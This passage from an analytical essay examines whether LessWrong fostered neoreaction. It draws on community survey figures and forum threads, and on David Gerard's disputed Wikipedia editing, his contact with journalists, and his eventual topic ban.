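The drop after 2013 is probably real. *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,503 respondents in 27 days, compared with 1,636 in 40 days for the previous survey, so the site was still active. By then many neoreactionaries had moved to their own blogs.

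The 2016 percentage is misleadingly low, however, because its denominator includes everyone who skipped the politics questions. Only 1,692 people, or 55 per cent, answered the question about their interest in politics. A table of charitable donations in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) groups respondents by political affiliation, and the groups total 1,515 people. The 28 neoreactionaries are 1.8 per cent of those, twice the usual figure. The 2012 percentage also uses every respondent, so it may be too low as well. The 2016 survey also went out to the whole "diaspora" of rationalist blogs and forums, so the number of neoreactionaries was about the same as in 2012 but in a much larger group.

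Neoreactionaries were heavily outnumbered by either method. The 2016 table lists 245 left-libertarians, 237 social democrats and 217 progressives. Among American respondents, 358 were registered Democrats and 72 were Republicans. But neoreactionaries were a large part of the small non-libertarian right. In a 2014 essay, Alexander wrote that only 4 per cent of users in the previous year's survey had identified as conservative once they could choose "libertarian" instead. Three of those four percentage points were neoreactionaries, whom he called "a bizarre local sect that wants to be ruled by a king". A non-libertarian right-winger on LessWrong in 2013 was therefore more likely to be a monarchist than an ordinary Republican. This may help explain why Gerard, who disliked the site's right-wingers in general, came to associate it with neoreaction.

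The surveys also depended on who chose to answer. Alexander, who ran the 2012 survey, warned in *2012 Survey Results* that it had reached "only a small sample" of the people who could be called LessWrongers. Some of his friends had built their lives around the community and never taken the survey. The results also implied that only about 600 respondents did more than read the site. If all 30 neoreactionaries were among them, they made up at most 5 per cent of that group, so they could have been more visible in the comments than their share of the readership would suggest.

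These percentages far exceed the general population's. If Alexander's "few hundred" neoreactionaries were 500 people, all American, they made up fewer than two in every million Americans, compared with about 30,000 in every million respondents to the 2013 survey. Even if this rough estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the disproportion would still be very large. Yudkowsky's phrase "to the extent this is greater than population average" is therefore much too cautious.

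A small part of LessWrong could also be a large part of neoreaction. About 50 respondents to the 2013 survey chose the neoreactionary label, which would be a tenth of a movement of 500 people or a hundredth of a movement of 5,000. Rationalists therefore can't easily argue both that neoreaction was tiny everywhere and that too few neoreactionaries were on LessWrong to matter to the movement.

Still, most obscure interests would look disproportionate on LessWrong. The 2016 survey found 31 futarchists, people who want governments to choose policies using betting markets, and they must be about as rare elsewhere as neoreactionaries. One user guessed that as many LessWrongers invented languages as were neoreactionaries, because only a limited number of Americans will join groups that do "complicated things involving words on the internet". To find out how many neoreactionaries came to their politics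 through LessWrong, someone would have to ask them where they first read Moldbug.

### Shared readers, or a way in?

Yudkowsky explained the excess by saying that Moldbug had brought some of his existing readers with him when he commented on Overcoming Bias. Another user argued this more broadly in 2016, after a Breitbart article said that neoreaction grew out of debates on LessWrong. Both writers appealed to "a certain type of contrarian nerd", the user wrote, so a few people read both and posted links from one community to the other. The user added, "The causality doesn't flow from us!" This explanation fits the dates of Yarvin's early posts and can account for the overlap without anyone being converted on the site.

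Anissimov's account of himself also fits this reply. He told TracingWoodgrains that he started volunteering for the Singularity Institute in about 2002, aged nineteen, and began reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009. He didn't discuss it with his colleagues because he feared that politics would overshadow the institute's work and alienate his LessWrong friends, whom he described as typical Berkeley liberals. He spoke openly only after he left the institute in 2012. He hoped to win over other rationalists but found them uninterested. Some linked to his blog, More Right, at first, but backed away when they saw how extreme it was. He ended up shunned and had to make new friends.

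This is one man's recollection, given years later to a writer who already thought the alleged link was spurious. It is still believable, and it weakens the idea that Anissimov's employer encouraged his politics. To a lesser extent, it also helps the critics, because Anissimov thought rationalists were worth trying to persuade and hid his views for several years, which others might have done too.

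The shared-audience explanation does less to show that LessWrong had no influence. In a 2014 thread where neoreactionaries explained how they came to their views, one user described first reading about heredity and intelligence and finding that neither conservatives nor libertarians had a satisfying response. Then somebody on LessWrong linked to Moldbug, "and here suddenly was a whole other narrative". The user was already interested in heredity but found Moldbug through LessWrong, and later gave up on the corporate state while keeping other parts of the philosophy. Elsewhere, a user who thought it "mostly incorrect" to identify neoreactionaries with LessWrong knew some who had met there and gone on to start their own blogs.

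Some users thought that LessWrong's way of thinking had made neoreaction easier to accept. It taught readers to distrust social consensus, and its concern with AI gave them a reason to study intelligence in detail. One user argued that this led easily to research on human intelligence that only neoreactionaries seemed willing to discuss openly. Another said that people who worry about AI often fear that many independent actors will fail to coordinate and cause a disaster none of them wants. Neoreactionaries made a similar complaint about democracy. These explanations are plausible, but if the site's habits of thought led naturally to monarchism, a community that had practised them for years should have produced far more monarchists than two or three in every hundred.

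It produced much more curiosity. One participant in the 2014 thread noticed that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but" seemed to outnumber those by actual neoreactionaries. Another called the subject "catnip" for LessWrong, because the debate could hardly happen anywhere else. A third had barely heard of neoreaction outside the site and complained that LessWrong gave the false impression that it mattered. These comments support Sandifer's witnesses, who remembered a larger group that took the ideas seriously without adopting them. They also give some support to RationalWiki's claim about where people encountered neoreaction.

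Rationalists answer that hearing someone out does not mean agreeing with them. One user said they had upvoted a neoreactionary's post because it was clear, and would have done the same for an equally clear post by a social justice activist. Alexander complained in the thread that people associated LessWrong with neoreactionaries, so they came there to ask about them, and the resulting threads strengthened the association. He wrote that there were "like ten of them here total". His own survey had found about 50, so he was either exaggerating or counting only those who still posted.

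Neoreactionaries also complained about LessWrong. One sympathiser wrote that they had left because it was a bad place to say anything politically incorrect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the site sheltered neoreactionaries. The same writer called neoreaction "another piece of the rationalist diaspora", which suggests that some people on that side saw it as an offshoot of rationalism.

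The most recent evidence is Yarvin's party around the 2024 Manifest conference, which old comment threads cannot explain. The conference took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong. By then anyone who went to the party knew who Yarvin was, so attending was a deliberate social choice, unlike sharing a comment section in 2008. But the party was Yarvin's own, and going to it did not require agreeing with him. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has since written that Yarvin quarrelled with rationalists and "apparently converted" some of them, without naming any. In LessWrong's 2023 survey of 558 users, the most common political labels were liberal (32 per cent), libertarian (25 per cent) and social democratic (22 per cent).

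## The dispute over Gerard's role in Wikipedia and the press

Outsiders are more likely to learn about LessWrong from Wikipedia or a newspaper than from its old threads or survey tables. TracingWoodgrains argues that what they read there about neoreaction is largely Gerard's work. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard used RationalWiki to develop the claim that LessWrong and neoreaction are linked, helped a friend with a book about it, and then cited an essay on that book in Wikipedia as if it were independent support.

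TracingWoodgrains admits that he is not neutral. He has never considered himself a rationalist but has many rationalist friends. He finally decided to write his essay after Gerard boasted of having given The Guardian background for a harsh article about a conference TracingWoodgrains had attended. His account is still easier to check than most hostile profiles, because Wikipedia publicly records every edit and he links to the ones he describes. When the essay came out, several LessWrong readers accepted the documented edits but found its account of Gerard's motives poorly supported.

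### From RationalWiki to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids original research. Editors may not add their own findings, however well informed, and must cite a publication that other editors accept as reliable. RationalWiki, which anyone can edit, would not do. Gerard therefore needed someone else to publish the claim before he could use it, and TracingWoodgrains sets out how he got it:

1. In 2014 Gerard added references to LessWrong to RationalWiki's neoreaction article, including Michael Anissimov's past job at the Singularity Institute.
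2. He helped Sandifer with *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. In her acknowledgments, she thanks him for pointing her to the sources she needed, and she cites RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk.
3. In September 2016 Adam Riggio published an essay about the book, *The Violence of Pure Reason*, with the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online academic forum.
4. Gerard cited Riggio's essay in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, explaining that he was adding more reliable sources for the claim about neoreaction.

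The result, in TracingWoodgrains' words, was a section "sourced to his friend's interpretation of his friend's interpretation of his pet ideas".

Each step seems to have happened, but that does not mean Gerard invented the claim. The footnote to RationalWiki concerns the basilisk, and Sandifer said that numerous former LessWrong users had told her about the neoreactionaries there. Riggio's part is also unclear. TracingWoodgrains writes that "they got another friend to review the book", and later calls Riggio a "friend-of-a-friend", but offers no evidence that Gerard or Sandifer arranged the essay. Still, Gerard was citing an essay about a book he had helped to make, in support of a view he had been promoting for two years, and a reader who followed the footnote would have had no reason to suspect this.

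TracingWoodgrains also leaves out a source that doesn't fit the circle. In June 2016, three months before Riggio's essay, Elmo Keep wrote in the online magazine Fusion that LessWrong's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology had attracted some readers "affiliated with the alt-right and neoreaction". Wikipedia's references list 5 October 2016 as the access date for both her article and Riggio's. The same person probably added them together, which would explain why Gerard wrote "sources" in the plural. Keep could have read RationalWiki, but nobody has shown that she did. Even without Riggio's essay, Gerard would have had a published source for a modest version of the claim.

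### Gerard's editing of the LessWrong article

Gerard started editing Wikipedia's LessWrong article in July 2014, two days after Slate published David Auerbach's piece on Roko's basilisk. Another administrator had already added a section on the basilisk. Gerard became the article's most frequent editor and, according to TracingWoodgrains, contributed most of its substance. For some time, the article's only reference to neoreaction was that writers had mentioned LessWrong "in articles about online monarchists and neo-reactionaries".

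In 2016, soon after publicising Sandifer's Kickstarter campaign, Gerard stopped another editor from deleting the reference to neoreaction. The editor then tried to put the reference in context by listing subjects that LessWrong users discussed more often. Gerard blocked this too, asking for reliable sources on those subjects and asserting that neoreaction was one of the two things the wider world knew the site for.

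When someone pointed out that neoreaction wasn't popular on LessWrong, Gerard himself added a survey showing that fewer than 2 per cent of users identified with it. Over the following years he questioned the survey's reliability several times. He eventually gave neoreaction its own section and deleted the survey from the article. Of all the edits TracingWoodgrains describes, this one is the hardest to explain as routine tidying, because the survey, despite its weaknesses, was the best available indication of how small the group was. Without it, readers of a whole section on neoreaction could easily have imagined a much larger group.

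In another edit, Gerard replaced a source showing that Yudkowsky disliked neoreactionaries with Riggio's essay, quoting its statement that Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase despite finding their racist politics disgusting". The article still said that Yudkowsky rejected them, but it now included a claim about his followers, and "many" is doubtful for a group of that size.

Gerard also removed material that reflected well on the site. In 2015 he cut a block of favourable text because "a Wikipedia article should not read like publicity material". In 2018 he deleted news of LessWrong's redesign, saying that no reliable source had covered it. Each edit is defensible on its own, but TracingWoodgrains complains that Gerard's edits, taken together, nearly always worked against LessWrong.

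They seem to have had some effect on readers, at least about the basilisk. One LessWrong user remembers looking the site up on Wikipedia before reading further and concluding that it was mostly right but oddly fixated on the basilisk. A friend of that user had dismissed everyone there as an idiot for the same reason. These are only two people, and neither mentioned neoreaction.

In 2019 several Wikipedia editors questioned the neoreaction section, and one of them, PDVk, deleted it. PDVk argued that all its sources had taken their content from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or, less often, from RationalWiki, and that Gerard was the only editor still defending the claim. Gerard called PDVk a fringe theorist and asked for proof. He also appealed for help on a noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed in the article.

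Before PDVk described circular sourcing, a LessWrong user planning a challenge to Gerard had suggested that he wrote things on his own site, waited for journalists to repeat them, and then cited the journalists. The user admitted that this would be the hardest part of the case to prove, and it still is, because it requires evidence of what particular journalists had read.

### Gerard's defence

Gerard answered that he followed published sources. When asked in 2019 whether the section was necessary, he asked in reply what was in the reliable sources. He has written elsewhere that if a reliable source covers something, editors should use it, and if none does, "then the real world didn't care". This is a serious defence on Wikipedia, where editors are supposed to summarise what others have published and can't remove a criticism merely because the people it concerns know it is exaggerated.

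He also regarded his opponents as advocates for their own movement. In 2017 he returned to LessWrong and warned users against advocacy editing and conflicts of interest. He told them that he was an expert on the subject because he was a prominent critic whom the sources mentioned. In a later dispute over effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to the rationalists, he argued that advocates for fringe movements are in a different position from non-advocates, however much the advocates insist on treating the two alike. He had a point, since many of the people who wanted the neoreaction section removed were LessWrong users, and some had discussed on the site how to get it removed.

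But an opponent can also have a conflict of interest, and Gerard had written against LessWrong for years and had worked on a book attacking its founder. He was also somewhat inconsistent about which publications he accepted as sources. He wrote of the Huffington Post on RationalWiki that "The truth is not in them", then defended it on Wikipedia as "perfectly normal". RationalWiki is partly a joke, so the contrast may not mean much. His use of Breitbart is harder to excuse. Gerard has made tens of thousands of edits removing sources that Wikipedia considers unreliable, yet he cited that right-wing site for the claim that neoreaction had grown out of LessWrong.

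Gerard had once been sceptical of Wikipedia's approach to sources. In his early days on LessWrong, he remarked that Wikipedia "generates absurdities like regarding newspapers as 'reliable sources'". He had also written most of a Wikipedia essay warning that editors with an agenda could turn the guideline on reliable sources into "a bludgeon". So he knew that a claim could satisfy Wikipedia's rules and still mislead.

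Gerard does not appear to have answered the charge of circular sourcing in any detail. When TracingWoodgrains asked him for comment, he said he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time and suggested that the blogger "cobble together something from the extant public records".

### Which reports came first

PDVk was wrong to say "all", because one of the sources predates Gerard's campaign. Klint Finley's article appeared in TechCrunch in November 2013, a few months before Gerard began his steady work on RationalWiki's neoreaction article and eight months before he edited Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. Finley wrote that neoreactionaries occasionally "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong", which TracingWoodgrains accepts as accurate. Finley's claim is much weaker than the one Gerard later promoted, because he described LessWrong as one of several places where neoreactionaries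 talked, but it shows that a journalist had noticed them there without Gerard's help.

In March 2016 Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos wrote in Breitbart that neoreactionaries had appeared "quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". Riggio had not yet written his essay and Sandifer's book was not yet out, so neither could have been their source. They could have read RationalWiki, where Gerard had been working on the subject for two years. TracingWoodgrains thinks they did, and calls the passage "a loose cribbing". When he asked them, Yiannopoulos did not remember the context, and Bokhari had not replied by the time TracingWoodgrains's essay appeared.

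The wording gives little support to the guess that Bokhari and Yiannopoulos borrowed from RationalWiki. The 2021 version of RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement* describes LessWrong as a place where outsiders could come across neoreactionary ideas. Bokhari and Yiannopoulos claimed that the movement began on LessWrong, which is false because Yarvin was publishing before the site existed. They also admired the neoreactionaries, calling them "fearsomely intelligent", and may well have picked up the story from people in the movement. If they did borrow from RationalWiki, they misstated its claim, and Gerard then found their error useful.

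Gerard also cited an article from about 2017 in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German daily. By then its writer could have found the claim on RationalWiki or Wikipedia, in Breitbart, or in Sandifer's book. The newspaper told TracingWoodgrains that two editors and a proofreader had checked the text, but that the notes no longer existed and nobody could reconstruct how the writer had worked. TracingWoodgrains's "best guess" is that the claim came from one of Gerard's articles, which is possible but can't be confirmed without the notes.

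Ana Teixeira Pinto had even more opportunity to draw on Gerard's work. In May 2019, in the academic journal Third Text, she connected Roko's basilisk and Anissimov's blog More Right with "a new configuration of fascist ideology". Gerard had spent years drawing attention to both, so he quite likely influenced her, directly or indirectly. But they were also the two most famous examples, so a scholar looking for links between rationalists and the far right would probably have found them without him. The interpretation, which ties fascism to neoliberal government, is her own.

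Gideon Lewis-Kraus's long article on Slate Star Codex, published in The New Yorker in July 2020, is the least likely of these articles to be Gerard's doing. TracingWoodgrains, who looks for Gerard's influence everywhere, calls it an excellent overview and says that Gerard would have preferred to keep such articles out of Wikipedia. Lewis-Kraus wrote after all the others and could have read any of them, but that is not evidence that he relied on Gerard. The same is true of most of the reports that followed TechCrunch's.

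### The New York Times and the editing ban

Gerard has described his contribution to a New York Times article about Scott Alexander's blog. In June 2020 Alexander announced that Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the newspaper, was writing the article and intended to use Alexander's real name. Alexander objected, citing his psychiatric patients and his own safety, since he had received death threats.

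The next day Gerard began editing Wikipedia's article about Alexander, and he soon became its most active editor. He removed most of the text that did not concern the dispute with the newspaper. He also added an academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name, and restored it at least six times after others took it out. TracingWoodgrains sees this as a way round Wikipedia's preference for leaving out names that people want to keep private. That reading is persuasive because Gerard kept restoring an obscure paper that had little to do with Alexander's reputation.

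Metz's article came out in February 2021. He wrote that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries but had also given them a platform, and noted that Alexander's list of recommended blogs had included Nick Land's. Gerard was pleased. He wrote that he had "sent Metz SO MUCH material" and could "see the ghosts" of it in the article, and said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's name. He also complained that the newspaper had put the story through a "mealymouthed centrist filter", and said that it was not the article he had wanted, though it was "good enough".

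These remarks are the best evidence that Gerard influenced the press, but he was boasting about his importance when he made them, and he does not say which passages he supplied. Reporters often use material from people with a grudge, so it matters whether they check it. Metz had no obvious reason to take Gerard at his word. He had spent years reporting on Wikipedia's internal quarrels, including several of Gerard's, and TracingWoodgrains describes the two as old rivals. Any reader could also confirm the point about Land's blog from an archived copy of Slate Star Codex. Gerard may have influenced which facts Metz chose and how the article treated Alexander, without making anything up.

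Gerard then took part in deciding what Wikipedia would say about an article he had helped produce. When another editor listed critical responses to the article from several writers and publications, including the libertarian magazine Reason, Gerard replied that none of them was a reliable source. But TracingWoodgrains notes elsewhere in the essay that Wikipedia's editors rate Reason as reliable.

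This time other editors pursued the matter. Wikipedia's rules say that editors should not edit the biography of anyone with whom they have a significant dispute, on or off the site. Gerard told his critics to stop "casting aspersions" and demanded evidence from his Wikipedia edits, which would have excluded most of what he had said about Alexander elsewhere. His allies argued that sanctions should prevent harm rather than punish. An uninvolved administrator then pointed out that Gerard had called Alexander a neo-Nazi and had contributed significantly to the newspaper article. The administrator described Gerard's conflict of interest as "obvious to anyone with eyes". The editors voted to ban Gerard from editing on the subject of Alexander. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban also ended his work on the LessWrong article.

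The ban is the closest thing to an official finding against Gerard in this dispute, and it supports the complaint that he should not have been editing Wikipedia content about people he was in conflict with. But the editors were judging his conduct towards Alexander, and did not rule on whether neoreactionaries had been active on LessWrong or on how Gerard had used Riggio's essay.

### Wikipedia in late 2026

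Gerard resigned as a Wikipedia administrator in July 2025 after other users opened a recall petition against him. Former administrators can still edit. That summer, he also took part in an argument about poor sourcing and conflicts of interest in Wikipedia's article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and referred to a LessWrong post about the article.

As of late November 2026, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong still covers neoreaction, though in milder terms. It says that the site "attracted some individuals affiliated with neoreaction" after it split from Overcoming Bias, and that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected the movement. Editors have restored the 2016 survey figure, now citing a 2020 academic book, *The International Alt-Right*, and have kept Pinto's criticism. The introduction still names neoreaction as one of three subjects that have brought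 the site attention and criticism, along with the basilisk and the Zizians, a fringe rationalist offshoot later linked to several killings.

The editors also no longer cite TechCrunch, Breitbart or the Frankfurter Allgemeine. They rely on Keep's Fusion article for the claim that LessWrong attracted neoreactionaries, and cite Riggio's essay only for the statement that Yudkowsky rejects them, alongside Yudkowsky's own post saying so. They also cite a June 2024 Guardian report on money that the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had given to LessWrong's owner. This is probably the article for which Gerard supplied background, but the editors cite it for the grants and not for neoreaction.

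Other editors could have removed the association in the more than five years since the ban, but they have kept a shorter version with the survey figure restored. This may be partly inertia, because editors tend to revise what they find and Gerard had decided early on that neoreaction deserved a section. But he was evidently not the only editor who thought it belonged in the article.
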